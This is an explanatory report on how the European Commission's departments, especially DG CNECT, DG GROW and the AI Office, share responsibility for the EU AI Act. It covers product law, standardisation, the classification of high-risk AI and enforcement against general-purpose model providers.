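# DG CNECT, DG GROW and the AI Office: who does what under the EU AI Act

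## How Commission departments share a law, and how EU product rules work

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, and its obligations take effect in stages. It bans a short list of practices, such as social scoring, and places strict requirements on AI systems it classes as high-risk. It also has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which developers build into many systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts job applications and AI used in robot-assisted surgery as examples of high-risk systems. The sorting software is high-risk because it influences hiring decisions, and the surgical system is high-risk because it is part of a product that can injure someone.

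The AI Act builds on the EU's existing system of rules for dangerous products, which makers of lifts and toys have worked under for decades. Two departments of the European Commission, the EU's executive, therefore have a stake in the Act. DG CNECT, the digital department, drafted it and leads on it. DG GROW, the department for the single market and industry, is responsible for the general rules on products and standards that the Act relies on.

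### How the Commission makes a law

The Commission has 27 members, one from each EU country, who together form the College. Under the Commission's current rules of procedure, *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3080* (2024), the College decides by a majority of its members. Each member has one vote, and all are collectively responsible for the result. The commissioner for agriculture is therefore as responsible for an AI proposal as the commissioner for digital policy. The president assigns policy areas to the commissioners, sets out each one's duties in a mission letter, and may change the assignments mid-term.

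The directorates-general (DGs) are departments of permanent officials below the College. Each DG reports to one or more commissioners but should be loyal to the College as a whole, according to the European Commission's *Working Methods* (2019).

One lead department, which the rules of procedure call the "service responsible", drafts each proposal. It has to work with other interested departments from the start and must consult them formally once the draft is well advanced. On politically sensitive matters, the responsible commissioner has to agree to the text before this consultation starts. The other departments then have at least ten working days to reply, and silence counts as agreement. In urgent cases the Secretariat-General, which works for the president, can shorten this to as little as 48 hours. The Legal Service sees practically every draft.

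A consulted department has no formal veto over a proposal for a new law, but the lead department must revise the draft in light of the comments it receives and explain why it has left any out. If the departments still disagree, the Secretary-General can mediate or arbitrate, and the commissioners' private offices meet weekly to settle what they can before the College decides. A consulted department has more power over implementing acts, the detailed rules that the Commission adopts under an existing law, because the lead department needs a positive opinion from every department consulted before it puts the draft to a vote of the member states' representatives.

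Once the College adopts a proposal, it goes to the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, to be amended and passed. The departments keep coordinating during the negotiations and after the law is in force. The lead department needs the College's approval before it can deviate from the Commission's original position.

### DG CNECT and DG GROW

The Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CNECT, also written DG CONNECT) is responsible for digital policy, including telecoms, online platforms, cybersecurity and AI. Since 2024 it has housed the AI Office, which carries out the Commission's own tasks under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Organisation of responsibilities of the Members of the Commission* (2024), a decision of the president, places DG CNECT under Henna Virkkunen, Executive Vice-President for Tech Sovereignty, Security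 and Democracy. Much of DG CNECT's legislation concerns networks and online services, but the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of products with digital elements, have extended its work into product law.

The Directorate-General for Internal Market, Industry, Entrepreneurship and SMEs (DG GROW) is responsible for the single market, industrial policy and small and medium-sized companies. It maintains the common template for product laws and the EU's rules on standardisation, and is responsible for many of the individual product laws. When the Commission began revising the template, a DG GROW unit ran the public consultation, according to LexisNexis' *Commission launches consultation on New Legislative Framework revision*. The department now reports to Stéphane Séjourné, Executive Vice-President for Prosperity and Industrial Strategy. Under the previous Commission,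 DG GROW and DG CNECT both reported to one commissioner, Thierry Breton.

### The New Legislative Framework, step by step

The template is the New Legislative Framework (NLF). Its basic idea dates from 1985, when the EU adopted the New Approach. *The Role of Standards in Future EU Digital Policy Legislation* (Micklitz, 2023) summarises this approach as binding legal requirements combined with voluntary technical standards. In 2008 the EU added common rules on testing, marking and enforcement. The core of that package is Decision 768/2008. *European product act* (Ashton), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, describes the decision as a set of reference provisions that lawmakers apply to each sectoral law. Regulation 765/2008, adopted the same day, covers accreditation, the public control of the bodies that test products.

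An NLF law begins with essential requirements, which set the result a product must achieve and let the manufacturer choose how to achieve it. The Lifts Directive, for example, requires powered doors to have a device that prevents people from being crushed, without prescribing a sensor or a closing force.

The engineering detail comes from standards. Under Regulation 1025/2012, the Commission sends the European standardisation organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, a request naming the legal requirements the standards should cover. For the AI Act, it requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, dataset quality, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, according to its question-and-answer page *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, JTC 21, drafts the standards with experts from industry, academia and civil society.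 Commission officials attend its meetings but do not write the standards.

A finished standard gains special legal force only once the Commission has checked that it matches the law and published its reference in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. A company that follows the standard then benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must assume its product meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. Companies may choose another technical solution, but then they have to show that it satisfies the law. Where suitable standards are missing, some product laws, including the AI Act, let the Commission adopt its own common specifications. Industry groups are wary of that power. According to Ashton, a political deal of June 2026 on other product laws lets the Commission bypass the standardisation bodies only as a last resort; otherwise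 it must ask them first.

Before selling the product, the manufacturer must carry out a conformity assessment. Decision 768/2008 sets out procedures for this, called modules A to H. Under module A, the manufacturer checks its own design and production. The other procedures involve an outside examiner, usually a notified body, which is an organisation that a national authority has designated to do this work. Under module B, the notified body examines the design, and another module covers production. Under module H, the notified body assesses the manufacturer's whole quality system. Lawmakers choose which modules to allow for each kind of product, with stricter ones for greater risks.

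If the assessment succeeds, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking, and the product can circulate throughout the EU. The marking is the manufacturer's own statement that the product complies, and no public authority has to approve the product first.

National authorities check products after they reach the market, which is called market surveillance. Regulation 2019/1020 lets them inspect products, demand corrections and order withdrawals or recalls. Ashton reports that the Commission itself judges market surveillance "insufficient", and that authorities checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, up from 82 in 2023.

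The AI Act uses this framework in two ways. First, it is an NLF law itself. The European Commission's *New legislative framework* page, which DG GROW publishes, lists it with the laws on lifts, toys and medical devices that follow the 2008 template. Its requirements for high-risk systems serve as the essential requirements, and standards from JTC 21 are to supply the detail. Second, Annex I links the Act to older product laws by listing them.

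Micklitz, writing for the consumer organisations ANEC and BEUC, objected that the EU had applied a model designed for industrial goods to digital ones without questioning it. His main concern was how relying on standards would affect consumers. He found consumer protection missing from the AI Act proposal and fundamental rights underdeveloped in it, but he saw no viable alternative to standards.

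### When AI in a product is high-risk

Article 6(1) of the Act sets the test, and an AI system must meet both of its conditions:

- The system is intended as a safety component of a product that falls under one of the laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product.
- That law requires the product to undergo a third-party conformity assessment.

A system that fails the test can still be high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, the Act's separate list of sensitive uses such as recruitment.

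A component is a safety component under the Act if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them, whatever its purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) use home heating as an example. An AI system that makes a gas boiler burn more efficiently has no safety purpose, but it is a safety component if its failure could cause carbon monoxide to form. A system that only learns when the household likes the heating on is not a safety component, because its failure would mean a cold room or a higher bill. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation of 8 July 2026 that amended the Act, wrote much of this reasoning into the law. It also excluded products that need outside assessment solely for reasons unrelated to health and safety,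 such as radio interference.

Some product laws, including the new Toy Safety Regulation, let manufacturers of certain products avoid the notified body if they apply harmonised standards in full. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), such a product still meets the condition about third-party assessment, so the AI system in it is high-risk even if the manufacturer avoids the notified body. The guidelines are a draft, and their general part leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. Under the amended Act, the manufacturer can still choose self-assessment, but only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. A toy maker could therefore need a notified body because of a gap in the AI standards, even though the toy standards are complete.

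### Sections A and B of Annex I

The consequences of passing the test depend on which section of Annex I lists the product law. For laws in Section A, such as those on lifts, toys, radio equipment and medical devices, the AI Act applies directly alongside the product law. The manufacturer follows the product law's conformity assessment, which also covers the AI requirements. To limit duplication, the European Parliament and Council instructed the Commission to adopt rules by 2 August 2027 that remove particular AI obligations where a Section A law already protects people at least as well.

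Section B lists the laws on motor vehicles, civil aviation, railways and marine equipment, among others. For products under these laws, most of the AI Act does not bind the manufacturer directly. The exceptions are the classification test, provisions on real-world testing and some final articles. Several of those final articles amend the sectoral laws to require the Commission to take the AI requirements into account when it writes new detailed rules for cars or aircraft. The requirements will therefore apply to a car maker only once they are in vehicle law.

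The split originally followed the type of legislation, with NLF laws in Section A and sectors with their own approval systems largely in Section B. The July 2026 amendment made this division less neat by moving machinery, an NLF sector, to Section B.

### A lift door, from requirement to inspection

The European Commission's draft guidelines give the example of an AI system that controls when a lift's doors close and detects obstacles between them. Even if its provider designed it to keep the lift running efficiently, it is a safety component, because the door can injure someone if the system fails to detect a hand. The Lifts Directive has its own list of safety components, but only the AI Act's definition counts for this purpose. Every conformity procedure in the directive involves a notified body, so the system also meets the other condition in Article 6(1) and is therefore high-risk.

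The lift company must then satisfy two sets of requirements. Under the directive, the doors must not crush anyone, and the company can show that they meet this requirement by following a harmonised lift standard. Under the AI Act, which will apply to such systems from 2 August 2028, the provider must, among other things, manage the system's risks, use suitable training data, keep logs, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. For instance, a detector trained mostly on adults standing upright might miss a small child. If the Official Journal carries references to AI standards by then, following those standards will also give a presumption of conformity with the AI requirements.

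A notified body for lifts examines both sets of requirements in one procedure. It can do this under its existing status if an authority has already verified its independence and competence, but it must apply for designation under the AI Act within 18 months of the July 2026 amendment's entry into force. The lift then receives its CE marking. If the doors later start to trap people, the responsible national market surveillance authority investigates. The AI Office does not take over the case just because the same company developed both the AI system and the general-purpose model it runs on, since the European Parliament and Council exempted Annex I products from that part of the Office's exclusive powers.

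### Which department holds which product law

The lift company deals with laws from two departments, the Lifts Directive from DG GROW and the AI Act from DG CNECT. Other manufacturers deal with laws from a different pair of departments, or with a law they might not expect DG GROW to handle.

| Product law | Section of Annex I | Department | Commissioner since December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts | A | DG GROW | Stéphane Séjourné |
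| Toys | A | DG GROW | Stéphane Séjourné |
| Radio equipment | A | DG GROW | Stéphane Séjourné |
| Medical devices | A | DG SANTE (health and food safety) | Olivér Várhelyi |
| Motor vehicles | B | DG GROW | Stéphane Séjourné |
| Civil aviation | B | DG MOVE (transport) | Apostolos Tzitzikostas |

DG GROW's list of NLF laws doesn't show which department is responsible for each law, since it includes medical devices and the AI Act itself. Medical devices belong to the health portfolio, and in the European Commission's *2025 Annual Progress Report on Simplification, Implementation and Enforcement* (2025), the health commissioner announced the revision of the rules on them as his own proposal. DG GROW, rather than the digital department, runs the directive on radio equipment. It also handles the approval rules for cars, although DG MOVE is responsible for transport. The president's allocation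 of December 2024 reflects this overlap, with the transport commissioner drawing on parts of DG GROW for the car industry action plan. Responsibility for aviation is clearer, since DG MOVE holds the law and its commissioner is responsible for relations with the EU's aviation safety agency.

For products in Section B, this division of work determines who writes the AI requirements that manufacturers will eventually have to follow. DG MOVE leads on the detailed rules for aircraft, and DG GROW leads on those for cars. DG CNECT, which drafted the AI Act, is one of the departments they consult.

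## 2019 to 2023: one commissioner for both departments

Thierry Breton, a former French finance minister and head of the IT company Atos, became commissioner for the internal market on 1 December 2019. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had first chosen Sylvie Goulard for the job, but the European Parliament rejected her. *Questions to Sylvie Goulard, Commissioner designate for Internal Market*, by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, divides the portfolio into three areas, each with its own department. The departments were DG CNECT, DG GROW and DG DEFIS, which the Commission created for the defence industry and space.

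Margrethe Vestager, who ranked above Breton, coordinated digital policy as Executive Vice-President for "A Europe Fit for the Digital Age" and also ran competition policy. Under the European Commission's *Allocation of portfolios and supporting services* (2019), the Secretariat-General supported her coordinating role, so she did not command DG CNECT's staff. The executive vice-presidents steered other commissioners' work mainly through six commissioners' groups, according to EARTO (2019), an association of research organisations. Agence Europe's *Von der Leyen team adopts new working methods* reports that all members of the Commission kept an equal say in decisions. Vestager could therefore set priorities and bring commissioners together, but the officials who wrote the AI Act worked for Breton.

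### From White Paper to proposal

DG CNECT was already working on AI before Breton arrived. In 2018 it set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI, whose 52 members wrote ethics guidelines and revised them after more than 500 submissions. Von der Leyen then promised legislation on AI within her first 100 days. In February 2020 the Commission instead published a White Paper, a document that presents policy options for comment.

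ZEW's *CV of Kilian Gross* names Unit A2 of DG CNECT as the drafter. Gross had taken over the unit only on 16 January. Gabriele Mazzini, a DG CNECT official, co-authored the White Paper and later co-drafted the proposal, according to European Angel Summit's *Gabriele Mazzini*.

The White Paper combined support for research and investment with binding requirements for high-risk AI. Slides by Scalzo (2021), another DG CNECT official, list the possible requirements: training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight. AI systems that were not high-risk could have carried a voluntary label. More than 1,250 stakeholders commented, and the European Commission described them as largely supportive of regulation.

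DG CNECT then had to choose a legal form, which would affect how much responsibility for AI it kept. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) compared a voluntary labelling scheme, a sector-by-sector approach, a general law for high-risk AI (with or without codes of conduct for other AI) and a general law for all AI. The sectoral approach would have left the AI rules for lifts and toys with DG GROW and those for aircraft with DG MOVE. The Commission preferred the general law for high-risk AI with codes of conduct, which gave DG CNECT one text covering all these products. Scalzo's working comments from November 2020 already describe a general framework combined with revised sectoral laws.

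That combination did not convince the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's internal body for checking impact assessments, which gave a negative opinion in December 2020. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2021) found the links to other AI initiatives, especially the planned liability rules, unclear and asked DG CNECT to explain which problems the revised sectoral laws would solve. It also wanted firm reasons for choosing the four prohibited practices and for the list of high-risk systems.

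DG CNECT resubmitted the assessment in February 2021, and the board approved it in an opinion dated 22 March. The board accepted the explanation of how the initiatives fitted together but still doubted the cost estimates. The draft put compliance at €6,000 to €7,000 per AI application, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, without clearly showing where the figures came from. DG CNECT had to address the board's remaining comments before formally consulting the other departments. The College adopted the proposal on 21 April, so DG GROW had at most a month to comment formally.

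DG CNECT also expected to run the law. The proposal's financial statement, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2021)206* (2024), assigns DG CNECT staff costs of €760,000 a year. The scrutiny board's cost table lists five full-time posts as the staff needed at EU level. Both estimates were made before general-purpose models were added to the text, on the assumption that national authorities would do nearly all the enforcement.

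### The machinery proposal of the same day

On 21 April 2021 the Commission also proposed a Machinery Regulation, COM(2021) 202, to replace a directive from 2006. DG GROW drafted the proposal. In the impact assessment the Commission had presented the AI law, the revision of sectoral safety laws and new liability rules as complementary initiatives, to be adopted in stages.

| | AI Act proposal | Machinery proposal |
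|---|---|---|
| Lead department | DG CNECT | DG GROW |
| Scope | AI systems in all sectors, with most duties for high-risk ones | Machinery, with or without AI |
| AI that performs a safety function | High-risk if the product law requires third-party assessment | On a list of high-risk machinery that requires third-party assessment |
| Main concern | Risks specific to the AI system | Safety of the complete machine |
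| Assessment | Through the machinery procedure | Through the machinery procedure |

DG GROW's list determined which AI in machinery would fall under DG CNECT's strictest rules, because the AI Act proposal made high-risk status depend on an outside assessment. DG GROW's proposal required one for software that performs safety functions, including AI systems, and for machinery with such systems built in. The old directive had let manufacturers assess listed machines themselves if they followed harmonised standards, but DG GROW's proposal removed that option.

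A factory robot might use AI to detect people and stop before it hits them. The AI Act would govern the detector, including whether its training data cover workers who crouch or carry large objects. The Machinery Regulation would govern how the detector fits into the robot, because the robot is still unsafe if the detector recognises a worker but the arm brakes too slowly. A single notified body would check both the detector and how it fits into the robot.

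The laws diverged. Parliament and the Council adopted the Machinery Regulation in June 2023, while they were still negotiating the AI Act and its definition of AI. The regulation's final list refers to safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, rather than to "AI systems". This wording is narrower because it leaves out systems that follow rules written by programmers. The European Commission had said in its 2021 impact assessment that most AI systems followed such rules.

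### What the AI Act took from product law and what it added

*Standardisation work in support of AI Act*, a DG CNECT presentation by André, describes the AI Act as product-safety legislation plus a "fundamental rights' layer". The product-safety part uses almost all of the New Legislative Framework, from requirements before sale to market surveillance. The impact assessment's glossary uses DG CNECT's definitions by default, but it credits its entry on the framework to DG GROW.

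The AI Act protects fundamental rights as well as safety, which widened the range of systems it covers. Traditional product laws address the risk that a machine could injure its user. The AI Act also covers software that could deny someone a job or a loan, much of which had never fallen under a product law. The Commission therefore needed a second route to high-risk status, based on what a system is used for, which became Annex III. It also added bans, duties for organisations that use AI systems, and a public EU database of high-risk systems outside the older product laws.

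Parliament's handling of the file expanded in the same way. *Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2021), a briefing from Parliament's research service, lists the internal market committee as provisionally responsible and Brando Benifei as rapporteur, the member who leads on a text. That committee also handled the machinery proposal. Parliament later put the civil liberties committee in joint charge of the AI Act.

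General-purpose models fitted the product template less well. Conformity assessment starts from a product's intended purpose. A notified body can test a door sensor because it knows what the sensor is for, but a large language model has no single purpose when its developer releases it. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, argue that such models risked falling entirely outside the framework, so lawmakers had to write new provisions.

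The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Parliament adopted its position in June 2023. Their negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023. It set basic duties for all providers of general-purpose models, added stricter ones for the most capable models, and gave supervision of these models to the AI Office. Under the Commission's original proposal, DG CNECT would have coordinated national authorities, but it now stood to become an enforcer itself.

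By then DG CNECT was also leading on a product law of its own, the Cyber Resilience Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2022. It applies the NLF to the cybersecurity of products from routers to operating systems. Some products fall under both this law and the AI Act, and the negotiators added a recital to the AI Act on how the two interact. Micklitz extended his criticism of the AI Act proposal to the Cyber Resilience Act, and also objected to what he called its "Self-Assessment by the Back Door".

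### The standardisation request of May 2023

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, in Implementing Decision C(2023) 3215, to write the standards for high-risk AI. The request covered ten areas, including transparency, robustness, quality management and conformity assessment, and set a deadline of 30 April 2025. The Commission did not address the request to ETSI.

DG CNECT supplied the content. André worked in Unit A.2, which had drafted the White Paper. According to his presentation, the Commission planned to follow the work by taking part in standards meetings, pressing for openness and a wide range of participants, and coordinating with the standards bodies and member states. In the request, the Commission told CEN and CENELEC to include smaller companies and civil society and to build on existing international standards, provided that the results remained fully in line with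 EU values.

The procedure came from Regulation 1025/2012, which DG GROW maintains. A committee of member states' representatives votes on each draft request, and the standards bodies then have a month to accept or refuse it. Because the request was an implementing decision, DG CNECT also needed a positive opinion from DG GROW, whereas DG GROW could only comment on the AI Act proposal.

The Commission sent the request before Parliament had adopted its negotiating position. This gave the standards writers more time, but they had to work from a text that was still changing. André's presentation, which dates from after the political agreement, announces an amended request. The amended request would have to cover all the mandatory requirements in the final law and add work on the energy use of AI systems and general-purpose models. The presentation lists the exact deadline for the standards as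 still to be confirmed.

### Can product law protect fundamental rights?

The most serious criticism of the AI Act's design is that it lets standards committees make judgements that normally belong to legislators and courts. Engineers can measure the closing force of a lift door and set a limit below which injury is unlikely, but there is no comparable limit for discrimination. If a recruitment system rejects more women than men, whether this is unlawful depends on the job, the reason for the difference and whether the employer had a fairer alternative. A committee that sets an acceptable gap in error rates is making a legal judgement of this kind, and the presumption of conformity gives it legal weight.

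Lewis and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that standards committees are equipped for this. The international and European standards bodies' own guidelines exclude legal compliance from their standards, which largely confines rights and ethics to non-binding reports. Large multinational companies supply most of the experts, since few smaller firms or civil society groups can afford years of meetings. Providers also assess their own systems for most uses in Annex III, including recruitment, before putting them on the market. The main exception is remote biometric identification. By contrast, an outside body examines the AI in a lift.

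Courts may not fill the gap. Lewis and colleagues point out that the EU's Court of Justice has considered whether provisions of the Charter of Fundamental Rights have direct effect, meaning that individuals can rely on them in court, for only four provisions. It accepted three, including the right to non-discrimination, and rejected workers' right to information and consultation. The AI Act's preamble names 17 rights. National enforcement is also fragmented. In Ireland, ten agencies and departments share market surveillance under the product laws in Annex I, and nine other bodies protect fundamental rights.

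The Commission's answer is mostly in the design of the law. The AI Act adds to data protection and non-discrimination law without replacing either, so a rejected applicant can still sue under those laws. Following standards is only one way to comply with the Act. The 2023 request required expertise in fundamental rights among the people writing the standards. The 2021 proposal let the Commission adopt common specifications where standards did not resolve specific concerns about rights.

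These safeguards make a poor standard less likely to go uncorrected, but they do not settle who should decide how much unequal treatment is acceptable. Rights experts can advise a committee and still be unable to outvote its industry members, and common specifications help only if the Commission is willing to overrule the standards bodies. The objection is therefore strongest for systems such as recruitment software, where the main danger is to people's rights and no outside body checks the provider's judgement. It is much weaker for the lift door, where the AI requirements mostly serve the same aim as the product law.

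### What Breton could decide

With a shared commissioner, DG CNECT and DG GROW could settle disputes in fewer steps. If they disagreed over whether the AI Act or the Machinery Regulation should cover a particular risk, Breton could decide before the matter reached the Secretary-General or the weekly meeting of commissioners' private offices. He could also coordinate the timing of the two proposals. He had no authority over the departments for medical devices, aviation or justice, whose laws the AI Act also affected.

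In January 2020, during Breton's first months as commissioner, members of Parliament's industry committee worried that he had moved too far towards digital policy, according to Agence Europe's *Thierry Breton reminds us that he is also commissioner of traditional industries*. Breton assured them that he was the commissioner for all industries. He had spent most of his speech on data, European AI and 5G, and had covered defence and space in a few minutes at the end.

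## The AI Office inside DG CNECT, from 2024 to direct enforcement in 2026

Thierry Breton signed the decision creating the AI Office on 24 January 2024, less than seven weeks after the political agreement on the AI Act. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) took effect on 21 February, five months before the Act entered into force. The Commission treated the matter as urgent because it wanted to start preparing before Parliament and the Council formally adopted the law.

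### Neither an agency nor a department

Article 1 of the decision makes the Office part of DG CNECT, and recital 6 subjects it to the department's annual management plan. Under recital 7, other Commission departments keep their functions, and the Office must not duplicate the work of EU bodies that act under sectoral laws. DG GROW therefore kept its product laws and the standardisation procedure. Under Article 3(2)(d), the Office helps the Commission prepare standardisation requests, evaluate existing standards and prepare common specifications.

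The Office also has no budget of its own. Under Article 8, its officials are existing DG CNECT staff who already worked on AI or were reassigned to the Office. The Digital Europe Programme, the EU's funding programme for digital technology, pays for the Office's other staff from its administrative funds and for the Office's operations from its AI budget. The Office therefore competes for people with DG CNECT's work on telecoms and online platforms, and for money with projects that promote AI.

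The AI Office does not have its own founding regulation, legal personality or management board, unlike an EU agency such as the one for aviation safety. It also has no director-general of its own who reports to a commissioner, so it is not a directorate-general. According to a footnote to the decision, it is not a "European Office" under the EU's financial rules either, a category for shared services such as the Publications Office.

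In *The AI Act*, a guide to the Commission's duties under the law, Kai Zenner points out that Article 3(47) of the Act defines every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission. Any power the Act gives the Office to fine a company therefore legally belongs to the Commission. The Office's staff can investigate and draft the decision, but the College of Commissioners is responsible for it, and the Commission's internal procedures apply.

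### How independent should the Office be?

In its negotiating position of June 2023, Parliament called for an independent AI Office with legal personality and a management board that included the national supervisors. That office would mostly have advised and coordinated, while the member states enforced the law. Under the final Act, the Office is less independent than Parliament wanted but has much more power.

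Zenner, who advised the German MEP Axel Voss during the negotiations, writes that under the December 2023 agreement the Office would have dealt only with general-purpose models. Its tasks later spread to many other parts of the Act, and in many chapters "AI Office" replaced "AI Board", the body in which the member states sit. Zenner thinks the member states gave up influence this way, probably without realising it. He also warns that other Commission departments could end up excluded from implementing the Act. Those departments could object by citing Article 3(47), under which the powers belong to the whole Commission, but the article does not require DG CNECT to share the daily work.

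Supporters of more independence can point to a conflict in the Office's mandate. The Commission told it to enforce the Act and also to speed up the development and use of AI to make the EU more competitive. The companies it investigates may also make the products it wants Europeans to adopt. There is also political pressure. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises New York Times reporting that fears about competitiveness slowed the Act's implementation, and a POLITICO report that the US government opposes international AI regulation. An agency would be further removed from commissioners who also negotiate on trade. The Act requires national authorities to work independently and impartially, which is hard to demand of member states while the EU's own enforcer answers to a politician.

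The Commission's model has practical advantages, however. Creating an agency requires a separate law and often a long dispute over where to put it, whereas DG CNECT could start at once with staff who already knew the legislation. The EU's Court of Justice has limited how much discretion lawmakers can give agencies, while the Commission has fined companies under competition law for decades. The Commission also enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, through DG CNECT, which makes it easier to coordinate cases that fall under both the DSA and the AI Act. Parliament can also hold a commissioner to account more directly than an agency's director.

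An agency would not necessarily have more staff, because Parliament and the Council would still decide its budget. It would do more to reduce the conflict between promoting AI and enforcing the Act, although the Commission could also reduce that conflict by moving the promotional work to another part of DG CNECT. Enforcement began only in August 2026, so it is not yet known whether the College would block a case for political reasons.

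### Units, leadership and staff

The European Commission's *European AI Office* page listed six units in May 2026:

- Excellence in AI and Robotics
- Regulation and Compliance
- AI Safety
- AI Innovation and Policy Coordination
- AI for Societal Good
- AI in Health and Life Science

Of the Office's six units, only "Regulation and Compliance" and "AI Safety" have names that refer to the Act's main concerns. The other four deal mostly with research, innovation and the use of AI. The Office also has a lead scientific adviser and an adviser for international affairs. The online encyclopaedia article *European Artificial Intelligence Office* lists Lucilla Sioli as the Office's head in March 2026. Sioli is an economist who joined the Commission in 1997 and was DG CNECT's director for AI and digital industry.

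The Commission's page listed more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrative assistants. By June the number had passed 140, with over 40 in the AI safety unit, according to Henna Virkkunen's reply to Piotr Müller, a member of the European Parliament. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. After revelations about Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, Müller had asked whether the EU had the expertise to enforce the rules. Virkkunen added that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was also helping DG CNECT.

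The Office's staff has grown far beyond the five posts the Commission estimated in 2021 that it would need, but its duties have grown too. Zenner counted 130 responsibilities for the Commission in the final Act and the 2024 decision, including 34 categories of enforcement work and 39 pieces of secondary legislation, guidance and codes. Senior posts have been difficult to fill. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* lists the head of the safety unit and the lead scientific adviser among them, although the unit did attract specialists from Google, the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute. The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser.

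The Digital Omnibus on AI requires the Commission to give the Office adequate resources, including enough permanent staff with technical expertise. This obligation is subject to the normal budget procedure, so it does not guarantee a particular number of posts. The Office can recover the cost of its work on AI systems from operators that break the rules, but fines go to the general EU budget.

### Exclusive supervision of general-purpose models

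Only the Commission can enforce the Act's rules on providers of general-purpose AI models. These providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also deal with systemic risks, which the Commission's statement in Fortune (2026) lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

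These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents and information, evaluate models and require access to them, and order providers to correct problems. It can also restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

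Others can bring problems to the Office. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert it to risks. Companies that build on someone else's model can complain if the provider withholds information they need, and people who work with a provider can report that provider confidentially.

### Direct supervision of some AI systems

The Act distinguishes AI models from the systems built on them, such as chatbots or recruitment tools. National authorities normally supervise the systems, but the original Act made an exception where the same provider had developed both the model and the system. Parliament and the Council widened this exception in 2026.

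First, the model and the system can now come from different companies if both belong to the same undertaking. A corporate group can therefore no longer change its supervisor by having one subsidiary train the model and another sell the chatbot. Second, the Office now supervises AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine under the DSA (one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU), regardless of who developed the underlying model.

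| AI system | Who supervises its provider |
|---|---|
| Chatbot from the company that developed its model | AI Office |
| Chatbot from a sister company of the model's developer | AI Office |
| AI assistant inside a very large platform, using any model | AI Office |
| Recruitment tool that an independent company builds on another company's model | National authority |
| Lift-door controller from the company that developed its model | National authority |
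| System that an EU institution uses for its own work | European Data Protection Supervisor |

The Office has exclusive power over AI systems built on a model from the same undertaking, with four exceptions: products under Annex I, such as lifts; critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply; certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities or financial institutions; and systems for the administration of justice. These exceptions do not apply to the rule on very large platforms and search engines.

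The Office's power also covers deployers, the companies that use a system, but only if they belong to the same undertaking as the system's provider. If an AI company sells a recruitment tool based on its own model, the Office supervises the AI company, while a national authority supervises the employer that uses the tool to choose between applicants. A discrimination case could therefore involve both the Office and the national authority.

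#### Powers and procedure

For these systems, the Office has the powers of a national market surveillance authority. It can ask for information by simple request, which a company may decline to answer, or require it by binding decision. A false answer can lead to a fine in either case. Inspectors can enter business premises, copy records, seal rooms and question staff. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive but cannot review whether the investigation is necessary.

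Before finding an infringement, the Office must send the company its preliminary findings. The company can offer commitments, and the Office can make these binding and close the case. If the Office finds an infringement, it can order changes and impose fines, which reach 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million for prohibited practices. A company that ignores an order can face daily penalty payments of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any of these fines and penalty payments.

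National authorities can still ask the Office to look into a system, and the Office must tell them within four months whether it will act and, if not, why. It must also notify a country's authority before restricting or withdrawing a system there.

#### Assessment before sale

Parliament and the Council also made the Commission responsible for the pre-market assessment of high-risk systems that the Office supervises and that need a third-party conformity assessment. The Commission must delegate the tests to notified bodies, which act on its behalf and charge the provider directly. If a notified body does the work badly, the Commission can withdraw the task at once.

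The group of systems is probably small, because most Annex I products are outside the Office's supervision. That leaves mainly remote biometric identification systems, to which the high-risk rules will not apply until December 2027. The change still matters for the division of work. Under ordinary product law, the Commission writes the rules and a notified body issues certificates in its own name, but for these systems DG CNECT will be responsible for both the certificate and any later investigation.

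#### ChatGPT and the Digital Services Act

The Office supervises ChatGPT on both grounds, because OpenAI developed the model and the chatbot, and the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine. A separate DG CNECT team enforces the DSA. For systems like ChatGPT, the starting point is the company's risk assessments and audits under the DSA, and the DSA team may ask the AI Office for its opinion. Officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

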